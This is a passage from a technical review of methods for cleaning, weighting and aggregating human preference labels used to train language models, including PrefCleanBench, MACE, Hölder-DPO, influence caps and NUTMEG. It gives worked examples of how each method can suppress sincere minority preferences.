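These results show that the criteria predict average preferences fairly well. They are weak evidence about minority preferences, because averaging the rankings can hide a minority before the comparison begins. Suppose 80 people rank three replies A, B, C, and 20 rank them C, B, A. The average positions are 1.4 for A, 2 for B and 2.6 for C, so the crowd's ranking is A, B, C. A set of criteria that produces this order has a perfect concordance of 1, yet it misorders every pair for the 20 people in the minority. Deleting every criterion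 that those 20 proposed would leave the concordance at 1.

For the same reason, the similar results for the two versions don't show that CoVal-core kept the views that matter to minorities. If few people hold a view, removing it will barely change how well the scores match the average. The scores from both versions matched individual people's choices a little over 60% of the time. That measure includes dissenters, but one overall percentage doesn't show whether most of the errors are in predicting their choices. A developer could find out by measuring accuracy separately for people who ranked the replies differently from the crowd.

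### Automated cleaning in PrefCleanBench

Removing statements by hand is impractical for a dataset with 160,000 comparisons, so developers have built automated methods. In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) compared 13 of them using a benchmark called PrefCleanBench. They cleaned four public preference datasets with each method, used DPO to train a small language model, Llama3-8B, on the cleaned data, and compared it with the same model trained on the original data.

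The methods differ in how they find suspect comparisons. One uses GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to score both replies and flags the label if the rejected reply scores higher. Another trains eight models on the dataset and flags the comparisons where the chosen reply has the smallest lead in score. A third uses six existing reward models and flags a label either when most of their scores contradict it or only when all of them do. Other methods ignore the label and assess the data by features such as the complexity of the prompt. After flagging a label, a method either removes the comparison or switches the label to the other reply.

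Yeh and Li used two measures. The win-tie rate is how often GPT-4o judged the cleaned model's reply to be at least as good as the original model's, on 200 test prompts. The average reward is the mean score a separate reward model gave the replies. The table gives the average reward for some of the methods.

| Cleaning method | Anthropic-HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
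| None | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Committee majority, remove | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Committee majority, flip | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| Unanimous committee, remove | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |
| GPT-4o, remove | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| Smallest leads, remove | 6.33 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
| Keep the most complex prompts | 6.72 | 4.00 | 7.03 | 6.52 |

Removing comparisons by committee majority was the only method that raised the average reward on all four datasets. It raised the reward in 30 of 32 combinations of dataset and training algorithm, including all four with robust DPO, which already corrects for flipped labels. The gain on UltraFeedback was small and disappeared when one alternative reward model was used for scoring. GPT-4 produced the labels in that dataset, so results on it can't show the effect of removing careless people.

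The committee-majority method had win-tie rates between 65% and 77%, but these look stronger than they are because ties count in its favour. If two equally good models tie on 30% of prompts, each has a win-tie rate of 65%.

Removing comparisons generally worked better than flipping their labels. Yeh and Li examined 50 comparisons that the committee had flagged in HelpSteer2 and found that many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request to describe products without any product data. Flipping can't repair a comparison in which neither reply could be good, and it makes a correct label wrong. Ghafouri and colleagues also found their clearest non-attitudes among greetings, so excluding those comparisons probably does little harm.

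Flipping worked better in a much larger project, *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which used two reward models to check labels and flipped those that the models contradicted. When people reviewed a sample, they agreed with 92% of the flipped labels and 86% of the labels that the models had kept. This human check, which PrefCleanBench lacks, suggests that most of the flips corrected real mistakes. But it can't rule out the loss of rare views. If every flip reversed a sincere view that one person in 20 holds, reviewers would still approve of 95% of the flips. Flipping such a view does more damage than removing it, because the data then record the contributor as supporting the other side.

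Label quality does not easily explain some of the PrefCleanBench results. On PKU-SafeRLHF, removing the comparisons that a majority of the committee flagged as mistakes raised the average reward from 6.32 to 8.48. Removing only those flagged unanimously, a subset that presumably contains the clearest mistakes, lowered it from 6.32 to 3.27. Such swings are a reason not to rely on small differences between methods.

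### Whether PrefCleanBench could detect lost minority views

Neither measure in PrefCleanBench could reveal that a method had deleted a minority's preferences. Each uses a single judge to rate replies, and the judge has no information about which contributors preferred what. Suppose most of the committee in the terminal diagnosis example favours telling the parent. It would reject all 30 choices in favour of family custom, including the 25 sincere ones. A model trained on the remaining data would more firmly recommend telling the parent, and a judge with the same preference would give it a higher score.

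The method for complex prompts kept about 6,000 prompts from each dataset. The training part of Anthropic-HH has 160,800 comparisons, so the method discarded around 96% of them, yet the average reward rose from 6.00 to 6.72. Such a measure would hardly reflect the loss of a few hundred minority judgements.

Yeh and Li accept that their evaluation can't measure how many bad labels a method finds or how many good ones it removes, since nobody knows the correct labels. They also warn that automated cleaning may remove minority viewpoints. They find that removing 20% to 30% of comparisons tends to work best for raising a judge's score. Fleisig and colleagues, who want to preserve the spread of opinion, recommend removing under 5% of contributors. A developer who shares that aim can't use Yeh and Li's figure to justify a filter.

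*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) treats the committee's warning sign as a reason to keep a comparison. It takes comparisons from a known minority and keeps only those that contradict a general reward model, because they show where the group's preferences are distinctive. This leaves between a third and a half of the data.

This approach also keeps mistakes, because they too tend to contradict the general model. Suppose a minority's preferences differ from the general model's on 300 of 1,000 comparisons, and 5% of all labels are wrong. The method would keep 285 distinctive preferences and 35 mistakes, so the error rate would rise from 5% among all labels to 11% among those it keeps. Disagreement with a reward model is therefore not enough to justify deleting an answer or treating it specially. The developer also needs evidence about who gave the answer and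 whether they would give it again.

A direct test for lost views would also require information about who the contributors are. A developer could set aside some comparisons from people with a stable minority view, clean the rest, train a model on them, and measure how well it predicts the comparisons that were set aside. If cleaning raises the average reward but makes these predictions worse, it is removing more than noise.

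### What an exclusion log should record

Outsiders can rarely check how a filter treated minorities, because researchers seldom keep or describe what they removed. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) used a language model to examine reports of 2,667 annotation tasks in 1,603 papers on language technology from 2018 to 2025. For 90% of tasks, the papers stated how annotators were recruited, but they released the guidelines for only 34% and described annotator training for only 19%. When Fleisig and colleagues asked other researchers for unfiltered data, they often learned that the spammers' responses no longer existed.

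A log of exclusions would let a developer reverse a decision and let others examine it. It should record:

- the rule for exclusion, and whether the developer set it before or after seeing the answers;
- the stage at which each exclusion happened, including applicants turned away during recruitment;
- the reason for each one, with separate entries for unusable, duplicate, ineligible, infeasible, objectionable and unpopular responses;
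- who decided, or which model and version, with its prompt and threshold;
- the original response, stored securely, along with any rewritten or merged version;
- the number of responses and people excluded, broken down by answer and by any background data the developer holds;
- the final result with and without the exclusions.

Kunilovskaya and colleagues also call for reporting the model version, prompts and decision rules when a language model annotates the data. These details also matter when researchers use a model to select responses for deletion, because a newer version may select different ones.

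A developer who checks only the counts can miss a biased filter. In the example of the 20% view, the filter removed 99 people who had said yes and 81 who had said no. If all 180 had been flipping coins, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in five, so the developer would see no clear reason to worry in the log. But 90 of the 180 had answered sincerely, and 54 of those belonged to the minority. The developer could discover this by asking a random sample of the excluded people the same set of questions again. About half of them would repeat their earlier answers far more often than expected by chance, and the developer could then restore their responses and loosen the filter.

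## Weighting responses and capping each person's influence

A filter either keeps a contributor or removes them. But someone who answers correctly 60% of the time still provides some information, though less than someone who is right 90% of the time. Reliability weighting estimates how accurate each person is and gives more weight to answers from more accurate people. An influence cap limits how far any one contributor can move the result, without requiring the developer to judge who is reliable.

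### How reliability weighting works

The standard method began with medical records. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate the error rates of people who record facts about patients, even when nobody knows the true facts. The problem is circular, because a developer who knew the correct labels could work out whom to trust, and one who knew whom to trust could work out the labels. The method starts from a guess and improves it:

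1. Guess the true label of each item, for example by majority vote.
2. Estimate each contributor's accuracy by comparing their answers with those labels.
3. Recompute the labels, giving more weight to the more accurate contributors.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results stop changing.

The version in *SkillAggregation* (2024) instead starts each contributor at a random accuracy between 50% and 100%. The lower limit matters because reversing every label and assuming that everyone is usually wrong would fit the answers just as well.

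Step 3 is a weighted vote, as *Doubly Robust Crowdsourcing* (2019) points out. If a contributor is equally accurate on both answers to a yes-or-no question, and p is that accuracy, their vote has a weight of

$$w = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

An accuracy of 0.9 gives a weight of 2.20, 0.6 gives 0.41, and 0.5, which is coin-flipping, gives 0. One contributor with an accuracy of 0.9 therefore outweighs five with an accuracy of 0.6, but not six. (The full method estimates a separate error rate for each true label, since someone may catch nearly every harmful reply but also flag many harmless ones.)

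Suppose five contributors answer ten questions. Ana and Ben match the majority answer on nine of them, Chi and Dev on six, and Eli on five. On question 10, Ana and Ben say yes and the other three say no, so the majority answer is no. After weighting, the two yes votes add up to 4.39 and the three no votes to 0.81, which reverses the result and makes the probability of yes 97%.

If the developer now treats yes as the correct answer to question 10, Ana and Ben match on all ten questions, Chi and Dev on five, and Eli on four. Chi and Dev's weights fall to 0. Eli's becomes −0.41, so his yes now counts as weak evidence for no. Ana and Ben's perfect records would give them infinite weight, which software usually prevents by adding a small constant to the counts.

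The procedure has worked well if Ana and Ben read the questions and the others guessed. But it would give the same result if all five read them and Ana and Ben happened to share a view.

The calculation also treats contributors' errors as independent given the true label, as *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) explains. *Fast Dawid-Skene* (2018) defends a similar assumption by arguing that crowdworkers usually don't know or influence each other. But strangers can misread an instruction in the same way. If three contributors with an accuracy of 0.9 agree, the formula gives odds of 729 to 1 that they are right. If all three relied on the same cue, the odds should be closer to 9 to 1. Fake accounts with identical answers benefit from the same flaw, because each one makes the others look more accurate.

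### MACE

Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE*, built a simpler model for workers on Mechanical Turk, some of whom clicked quickly to earn more. One of the three filters that Fleisig and colleagues tested uses this model. In MACE, a contributor either gives the true label or "spams", which means giving an answer unrelated to the true label. Each contributor has a trust score, which is the probability that they are not spamming on a given item, and a set of probabilities for the answers they give when they spam. The software estimates these values by the same kind of alternation, from 100 random starting points, and keeps the solution that fits the answers best.

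The researchers tested MACE on three language tasks for which experts had supplied correct answers. When the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, MACE recovered 93% of the correct labels, compared with 90% for a majority vote. For judging the order of events, MACE recovered 94% and the majority vote 93%, and for the meanings of words both reached 99%. MACE had a larger advantage in identifying reliable contributors. Trust scores from the better of its two versions had a correlation of 0.90 or 0.91 with contributors' actual accuracy on every task, compared with 0.73 to 0.81 for a contributor's average agreement with others.

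Hovy and colleagues also argue for weighting people instead of excluding them. Removing whoever agrees least with the others always raises the level of agreement, whether or not their work was bad, so a developer who uses agreement as the measure has no natural stopping point until one contributor is left.

### Why dissent looks like inaccuracy

All of these tasks have correct answers. Dawid and Skene's method and MACE both assume one true label per item, and on a question of value that label will usually be the majority's view. Both methods then count every sincere dissent as a mistake. The table shows the weight Dawid and Skene's method would give contributors who make no careless errors but disagree with the majority on some share of the questions.

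| Share of questions on which the contributor dissents | Estimated accuracy | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 2.20 |
| 25% | 0.75 | 1.10 |
| 40% | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.40 | −0.41 |

A contributor who dissents on 40% of the questions gets the same weight as someone who reads one question in five and flips a coin for the rest. At 50% dissent, as in the earlier example of 20 questions, the minority member and the random responder both have no influence. Above 50%, the method counts a dissenter's answers against the view they express. MACE avoids this last result because it ignores an answer with the lowest trust score and never treats it as evidence for the opposite answer.

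On divisive questions, a minority would lose a simple vote even without weighting, but its members also keep their low weight on questions where they are in the majority. Suppose 60 of 100 contributors have a weight of 2.20, and the other 40 have a weight of 0.41 because they dissented on earlier questions. On a new question, all 40 say "yes", as do 25 of the 60. "Yes" gets 65 of the 100 votes, but its total weight is 71, against 77 for "no", so the model records "no" as the true answer.

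*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025; see the next section) found in simulations that MACE recovered a minority's labels less accurately as the groups disagreed on more items.

MACE can also leave out the items whose answers are least certain. Leaving out the least certain 10% of items raised its accuracy from 93% to 95% on the sentence task and from 94% to 97% on the order of events. On questions of value, the uncertain items would often be the ones people disagree about most.

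A developer can avoid much of this harm by estimating reliability only on check questions that every careful reader should answer the same way. In the 20-question example, the minority matched the majority on all ten agreed questions, so it would keep its full weight, while random responders would still get a weight of about 0. MACE lets developers supply known answers for some items.

The log-odds formula is the wrong way to measure opinion because it is designed to find a single correct answer. Someone with an accuracy of 0.99 on the check questions would get a weight of 4.60, more than twice the weight of someone with an accuracy of 0.90, but their preferences don't deserve to count twice as much. A simpler rule is to give full weight to everyone who does clearly better than chance.

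### Training losses that tolerate wrong labels

Reliability weighting requires several answers per item and a record of who gave them. Many preference datasets have only one label per comparison and no contributor identifiers, so some developers instead change the loss, the penalty that training minimizes.

Label smoothing assumes that a fixed share ε of labels is wrong and trains the model on a mixture of the recorded choice and its opposite. With $L(A,B)$ as the ordinary penalty when A is the recorded favourite, the smoothed penalty is

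$$(1-\varepsilon)\,L(A,B) + \varepsilon\,L(B,A)$$

Eric Mitchell proposed this version of DPO, called conservative DPO, in 2023. Robust DPO has a minus sign where this formula has a plus, so the two methods move the score gap in opposite directions. The table shows both with ε at 10%.

| Recorded share for A | Ordinary score gap | Gap with label smoothing | Gap with robust DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
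| 70% | 0.85 | 0.66 | 1.10 |
| 98% | 3.89 | 2.03 | No limit |
| 100% | No limit | 2.20 | No limit |

Label smoothing stops the model from becoming too confident. It pulls every result towards an even split, so the majority's reply still wins but by less. This may happen to benefit a minority, but it also weakens unanimous judgements. If everyone prefers a refusal to instructions for making poison, the smoothed model behaves as if one person in ten would choose the instructions.

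If robust DPO assumes that 10% of labels are flipped, even a unanimous view should appear as a 90–10 split. A 98–2 split is more lopsided than that, so training pushes the gap between the two responses' scores up without limit. Any view with less than 10% support then disappears from the fitted scores.

*Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne, 2025) proposes a loss, Hölder-DPO, that doesn't need a flip rate in advance. In ordinary DPO, if p is the probability the model gives to the recorded choice, that label's influence on the scores is proportional to 1 − p. Hölder-DPO multiplies this by $p^\gamma$. The researchers set γ to 2 in most of their tests.

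| Probability of the recorded choice | Pull in DPO | Pull in Hölder-DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.081 |
| 70% | 0.30 | 0.147 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.125 |
| 30% | 0.70 | 0.063 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.009 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.0001 |

As a label becomes less probable, its influence on training in Hölder-DPO rises and then falls back towards zero, a property statisticians call redescending. Fujisawa and colleagues prove that Hölder-DPO has this property and that DPO, conservative DPO, robust DPO and two other variants do not.

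Researchers compared Hölder-DPO with DPO and robust DPO by training models on data in which they had randomly flipped up to 40% of the labels. In a test on multilingual conversations with 40% of the labels flipped, GPT-4 preferred an eight-billion-parameter model's replies to reference replies 63% of the time when the model was trained with Hölder-DPO, compared with 58% for DPO and 57% for robust DPO.

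The trained model can also pick out suspect labels. It uses its own probabilities to estimate the share of labels that are wrong, then flags that share, choosing the least probable labels. In a test on film reviews with 40% of labels flipped, it estimated that only 24% were wrong, but 93% of the labels it flagged were wrong.

### What Hölder-DPO does to rare but valid preferences

Hölder-DPO assumes that a model which has learned the true preferences will give wrong labels a probability close to zero. This is reasonable when people agree and someone occasionally clicks the wrong button. On a contested comparison, however, a sincere minority answer is also improbable under the majority's scores, and the loss treats it like a wrong label.

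Moderate splits are at risk too. For N labels with probabilities $p_i$, the loss that Fujisawa and colleagues use in training is

$$-\frac{1+\gamma}{N}\sum_i p_i^{\gamma} + \frac{\gamma}{N}\sum_i p_i^{1+\gamma}$$

Suppose a model can fit the pair with the 70–30 split over the terminal diagnosis without affecting any others. DPO settles at a 70% probability of choosing A. With γ at 2, the Hölder-DPO loss keeps falling as that probability rises to 100%, and the same happens even with a 51–49 split. In practice, training stops before any probability reaches 100%, and similar prompts affect each other's scores, but the loss still pushes the probability of the majority's choice upward.

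With γ at 1, the loss settles at 70% and the minority keeps its share. But this setting was much worse at finding errors in the film-review test, where only 64% of the labels it flagged were wrong. The researchers list their coarse approximation of the second term as a limitation. If that term covered both possible answers instead of only the recorded one, the loss would also settle at 70% with γ at 2.

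The tests with randomly flipped labels can't reveal this problem, and neither can Pan and colleagues' tests. On Anthropic's unaltered HH data, Hölder-DPO estimated that about 25% of the labels were wrong, and removing the suspect labels raised GPT-4 win rates for every training method. Ordinary DPO on the cleaned data beat Hölder-DPO on the original data. The researchers read some of the removed comparisons and found that many involved harmful requests to which both replies gave information. Some of those labels may be arbitrary, but others may be sincere judgements about which reply was less harmful.

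### Capping each person's influence

The voting rule that Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024) propose in *Robust Sparse Voting* limits each person's influence equally, whereas the methods described so far treat some labels as more credible than others. The rule is for votes in which people score a few of many options, as happens when contributors rate AI replies. It has a property they call Lipschitz resilience, which means that removing any one person's scores changes the result for each option by at most L, a number the developer chooses. A group of F people can therefore change the result for any option by at most F × L.

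An ordinary average doesn't limit one person's influence if scores are unbounded, because a single extreme score can move it by any amount. The median, or middle score, is less sensitive to extreme scores, but one person can still shift it a lot when few people have scored an option or when opinion is evenly divided. If ten people score a reply at 0 and ten score it at 1, the next person's score can set the median to either 0 or 1.

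The researchers' alternative is the quadratically regularised median. For scores $\theta_n$, it is the value z that minimises

$$\frac{z^2}{2L} + \sum_n |z-\theta_n|$$

The sum alone would give the median. The first term pulls the result towards zero, more strongly the further it is from zero. Each contributor pulls the result towards their own score with the same force, however extreme that score is. The table compares the three rules with L at 0.1.

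| Scores for a reply | Average | Median | Regularised median |
|---|---|---|---|
| One score of 100 | 100 | 100 | 0.1 |
| Three scores of 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Twenty scores of 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Twenty scores of 0.5 and one of 100 | 5.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Ten scores of 0 and eleven of 1 | 0.52 | 1 | 0.1 |

A developer who uses this rule has to decide what zero means, since replies with few scores stay close to it. If three people all give a reply 0.5, its final score is only 0.3. This can affect minorities in particular. If only members of a small religious group score replies about its main festival, those replies will stay close to neutral even when every member agrees about them.

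Such a cap also requires scores. A developer with pairwise comparisons could first fit a separate set of scores for each contributor, or could just limit how many comparisons each person supplies. The limit is a rough substitute because it does not bound how much a few labels can change a neural network.

### Putting different people's scores on one scale

People use rating scales differently. One contributor's 6 may mean the same as another's 9, and someone who has seen only good replies may give a decent one a low score. Rescaling each person's scores separately doesn't solve this. In an example from Allouah and colleagues, everyone agrees that four options deserve −2, −1, 1 and 2. Half of the voters score only the first three, as −3, −2 and 0, and the other half score only the last three, as 0, 4 and 6.

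The researchers' algorithm, Mehestan, handles this in four steps:

1. Rescale each person's scores to run from 0 to 1. The first group's scores become 0, 1/3 and 1, and the second group's become 0, 2/3 and 1.
2. Compare people on the options they have both scored, and stretch or shrink their scores to match. Here both groups put a gap of 2/3 between the second and third options, so nothing changes.
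3. Shift each person's scores up or down to match. The first group's scores are 1/3 higher on the shared options, so each group moves 1/6 towards the other.
4. Combine the adjusted scores for each option with the regularised median.

After step 3, both groups agree on −1/6, 1/6, 5/6 and 7/6. The gaps between neighbouring options are 1/3, 2/3 and 1/3, in the same proportions as the true gaps of 1, 2 and 1. Averaging the scores after step 1 would have given 0, 1/6, 5/6 and 1, with the middle gap four times as large as the others instead of twice. A saboteur could also use the comparisons in steps 2 and 3 to distort other people's scales, so the algorithm limits extreme values there too. It divides L by seven at each stage to keep the total effect below L.

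Allouah and colleagues prove that Mehestan recovers a unanimous view if enough people score each option. With L at 0.1, the proof requires more than 1,280 scores for each of the four options in the example. A smaller L gives better protection but requires proportionally more scores.

The tests used fewer people, with 150 simulated voters and 300 options. The researchers gave each voter a personal scale, hid most of the scores, and measured how closely each method's results correlated with the true scores.

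| Condition | Result |
|---|---|
| Plain median | Failed to recover the true scores |
| Rescaling each voter, then taking the median | Best when voters had scored very few options, but never fully accurate |
| Mehestan, enough scores and no saboteurs | Recovered the true scores; setting L to 0.1 reduced accuracy slightly |
| Mehestan with saboteurs | Much better with L at 0.1 than with no cap |

The saboteurs all submitted the same random scores and scored every option, while honest voters scored about 8% of the options. At that rate, 150 honest voters supply about 12 scores per option, and 12 saboteurs would supply as many. A cap therefore matters even when saboteurs are a small share of contributors.

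All honest voters in these tests had the same underlying preferences, so the results show how well Mehestan recovers shared preferences but not how it treats disagreement. The researchers conjecture that no algorithm with this kind of cap can be guaranteed to recover even a majority's view when some people disagree and scores are sparse.

### Sincere minorities and multiple accounts

A cap applies to everyone, so nobody has to judge who is sincere, but it also limits the influence of sincere minorities. Suppose 88 contributors give a reply 0.8, and 12 members of a religious minority give it −1 because it insults them. The average is 0.58. The regularised median, with L at 0.1, is 0.8, the same as if the 12 had not taken part. Twelve saboteurs who gave the same scores would also have had no effect. The regularised median also doesn't reflect how strongly the 12 feel, since scores of −100 would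 have the same effect as scores of −1.

The cap is still better than reliability weighting, because it never reduces the 12 contributors' weight based on how they answered earlier questions. On a question where opinion divides evenly, they therefore have as much influence as anyone else.

The guarantee applies to accounts, and one person can have several. With L at 0.1, someone with ten accounts can move a result by up to 1, enough to move a reply from neutral to the top of a scale that ends at 1. The limit of F × L still holds, but one person can raise F by adding accounts. Allouah and colleagues note that Facebook removed 15 billion fake accounts in two years.

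Their method also works when accounts have different voting rights, and the limit then depends on a group's total voting rights. A developer could give each unverified account a tenth of a verified person's vote. This would reduce the damage from fake accounts, but it would also reduce the influence of real people who can't prove their identity or would be in danger if they did. Members of a persecuted religious minority, for example, may have the strongest reasons to stay anonymous.

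### Contributors who misreport to get their way

A contributor with one account and sincere preferences may still gain by answering dishonestly. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with an example of two contributors. One cares only about how warm a reply is, and the other only about how detailed it is. Reply A scores 0.5 on both qualities. Reply B scores 0.75 for warmth and 0 for detail.

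| | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| Contributor who wants warmth, honest | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Contributor who wants detail, honest | 0.5 | 0 |
| Honest total | 1 | 0.75 |
| Contributor who wants warmth, pretending to dislike detail | 0 | 0.75 |
| Total after misreporting | 0.5 | 0.75 |

The first contributor can make B win by pretending to dislike detail, gaining 0.25 while the other loses 0.5. These false answers are invalid, but they would pass the tests for random clicking because the contributor can repeat them next month.

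Most research on noisy labels assumes that errors are unintentional. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with one existing method for combining several people's rewards, a single contributor who misreports preferences strategically can in the worst case reduce the group's total benefit to almost nothing. This can happen when the contributor strongly disagrees with the others and exaggerates a preference about a feature nobody really cares about.

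A method is strategyproof if no contributor can do better by misreporting. The researchers prove that, in the worst case, any strategyproof method with k contributors achieves at most 1/k of the best possible total benefit, or 1% with 100 contributors, however much data the developer collects. The proof uses a well-known theorem that, with three or more options, a strategyproof voting rule must either always follow one particular person or always choose between the same two options. The first kind of rule works badly if everyone else disagrees with that person, and the second if nobody likes either option.

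This result covers every possible set of preferences, and a developer can do better by assuming more about the problem. Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that a reply's value is a weighted sum of known features and that the system can adjust each feature independently, for example by adding detail without losing warmth. Their method then works as follows:

1. Estimate how much weight each contributor gives to each feature, with a margin of error.
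2. For each feature, take the median of the contributors' weights.
3. Choose the behaviour that does best under the least favourable medians within the margins of error.

The median removes most of the reason to exaggerate. If five contributors give detail weights of −1, 0, 1, 2 and 3, the median is 1. The person at 3 wants a higher median, but reporting 10 changes nothing. The person at 0 wants a lower one, but can only change it by reporting a number above 1, which raises it. In practice, estimation errors leave a small incentive to misreport. The proven limit on what a person can gain by misreporting shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons per person, so four times as many comparisons cut it in half.

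The method needs a lot of data from each person. One part of the proven limit on its losses grows with the number of contributors and shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons each contributor makes. To double the number of contributors without increasing that part, a developer would need four times as many comparisons from each, or eight times as many in total. Real losses may be well below the limit, but the paper is theoretical and reports no tests with people.

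Using the median can also discount a minority's strong feelings. The researchers' guarantee relies on the median being close to the average when there are many contributors. Suppose 88 people give mockery of a religious group a weight of 0.1 because they find it mildly amusing, and 12 members of the group give it −1. The average is about −0.03, which would steer the system away from mockery, but the median is 0.1, which would steer it towards mockery. The median keeps the 12 from gaining influence by exaggerating their objection, but it also keeps their real objection from counting in full.

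### Paying for honest answers

Payment can give contributors a reason to be careful or honest that the aggregation rule doesn't provide. Liu and colleagues study people who answer at random to save effort. A company can't see how much care a contributor takes, so it must base pay on a sample of their work. A common approach is to compare that sample with an expert's answers, but on questions of preference this would penalise sincere disagreement and encourage people to guess what the expert thinks. Liu and colleagues instead propose checking whether contributors agree with their own earlier answers.

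They compare a fixed bonus for everyone above a threshold with pay that rises steadily with measured consistency. Both leave the company worse off than if it could observe care directly. With steadily rising pay, this shortfall is inversely proportional to the number of answers checked, so checking 100 answers instead of 25 cuts it to about a quarter of its size. With a fixed bonus, the same increase would cut it only to about 42%. Someone who always clicks the left-hand reply could earn the full amount under either scheme unless the developer swaps the replies' positions.

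This kind of pay doesn't deter people who want to influence the result, since a strategic contributor can be perfectly consistent. Kleine Buening and colleagues mention payment rules designed for that problem. Many extend the idea, taken from auctions, that contributors pay for the loss their participation causes others. In the example of the two replies, the contributor who pretends to dislike detail would gain 0.25 but owe 0.5, the other person's loss. If that contributor answered honestly, they would owe nothing, because the other person alone would also have chosen A.

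The researchers consider it impractical in many real settings to charge people for changing the result. In a public consultation, such charges would discourage people with little money from taking part, and a minority would have to pay whenever its votes decided an outcome that the others disliked.

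## Keeping groups or individuals separate

Reliability weighting gives less weight to sincere dissenters because it compares everyone with the same answer. Estimating each group's or person's judgements separately avoids this. The developer can then combine the estimates or keep them apart.

Suppose the 100 contributors in the terminal diagnosis example come from two communities, one of 80 people and one of 20.

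| | Larger community | Smaller community | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sincerely chose A (tell the parent) | 63 | 2 | 65 |
| Sincerely chose B (follow family custom) | 9 | 16 | 25 |
| Chose at random, half of them A | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Recorded share for A | 84% | 15% | 70% |
| Recorded score gap | 1.64 | −1.73 | 0.85 |
| Gap without the random responders | 1.95 | −2.08 | 0.96 |

(A negative gap favours reply B.)

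Splitting the data by community exposes a disagreement that the pooled gap of 0.85 hides, but the random responders' noise remains and still shrinks the gap in both communities. Kraus and Kroll make the same objection to keeping every answer on a subjective task. Treating all disagreement as noise is also a mistake. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) describes earlier research on judging whether one sentence follows from another. That research found that disagreement persists as more ratings are collected, which noise alone can't explain.

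To remove noise and keep disagreement, a developer can judge each contributor's reliability against that contributor's own group.

### How NUTMEG works

Ivey and colleagues built NUTMEG to do this. It extends MACE by giving each item one true label per group instead of one for everybody. The model describes how every recorded answer comes about:

1. Each group has a true label for each item. Before seeing any answers, the model gives every possible label the same probability.
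2. Contributor j takes an item seriously with probability $\theta_j$, and otherwise spams, ignoring the group's label.
3. A contributor who takes the item seriously gives their own group's label.
4. A contributor who spams draws an answer from a personal set of probabilities, $\xi_j$. These can describe someone who flips coins or someone who nearly always clicks "yes".

The software knows only the answers and who belongs to which group. Like MACE, it estimates the labels and the reliabilities together.

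For example, two members of the smaller community might disagree on a yes-or-no question. One, with a reliability of 0.9, says yes, and the other, with a reliability of 0.2, says no. If both flip a coin when they spam, the first gives the community's label 95% of the time and the second 60% of the time. The odds that the label is yes are then (0.95/0.05) × (0.40/0.60), or about 13 to 1, which is a probability of 93%. The larger community's answers don't affect this figure, however many there are.

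The labels in turn determine the reliabilities. If the community's label is yes, the first contributor's matching answer was serious with a probability of 0.9/0.95, or about 95%. The second contributor's answer doesn't match, so the model classifies it as spam, because the model has no way to represent a serious answer that differs from the community's label.

That rule has a drawback in the diagnosis example. NUTMEG would assign label A to the larger community and label B to the smaller one, and would treat nine sincere members of the larger community and two of the smaller as spamming on this item. If they dissent often, their estimated reliability falls. NUTMEG therefore protects the minorities that a developer has named, but it treats a minority within a group as MACE would.

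Because NUTMEG treats the groups' labels as independent, fitting it amounts to running MACE separately on each group, except when nobody from a group has labelled an item. NUTMEG then finds other items that the missing group did label and on which the remaining groups had the same estimated labels, and averages the missing group's results on those items. If the smaller community usually agrees with the larger one, this step will fill in the larger community's view, even on an item where the two would have disagreed.

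### The simulation

Nobody knows the true opinions behind a real dataset, so Ivey and colleagues first tested NUTMEG on simulated people. They created 150 contributors, 80% of them in a majority group and 20% in a minority, and 500 items with two possible answers. Each item received five labels, so each person labeled about 17 items. The share of items on which the groups disagreed ranged from 0% to 100%, and the share of random answers ranged from 0% to 25%.

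NUTMEG, a majority vote, Dawid and Skene's method, MACE and two related models all recovered the majority's opinions well. As the groups disagreed on more items, the other five became steadily worse at recovering the minority's opinions, while NUTMEG remained accurate. NUTMEG's accuracy for the minority fell by an average of 4.22% as the share of random answers rose from 0% to 25%.

NUTMEG also estimated individual contributors' reliability more accurately than MACE. Its estimates had an average correlation of 0.81 with contributors' true reliability, compared with 0.58 for MACE. A developer who relied on MACE could mistake good contributors from groups that disagree with each other for poor ones.

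NUTMEG was less accurate about how often the groups disagreed. It overestimated disagreement when the groups nearly always agreed and underestimated it when they nearly always disagreed, and random answers made both errors larger. A developer could therefore find a small difference between two groups that don't differ.

The simulation follows NUTMEG's assumptions. Everyone in a group shares one opinion, the group labels are correct, and spammers choose answers at random. NUTMEG can also represent spammers who repeat one answer, as some did in Fleisig and colleagues' data, but the simulation didn't include them.

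### How small a group can be

A second simulation varied the size of the minority and the number of labels per item. Here 10% of answers were random and the groups disagreed on 20% of items. The table shows how often NUTMEG recovered the minority's opinion.

| Labels per item | Minority of 10% | Minority of 20% | Minority of 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 62% | 74% | 83% |
| 5 | 72% | 85% | 92% |
| 9 | 82% | 93% | 99% |
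| 15 | 89% | 99% | 100% |

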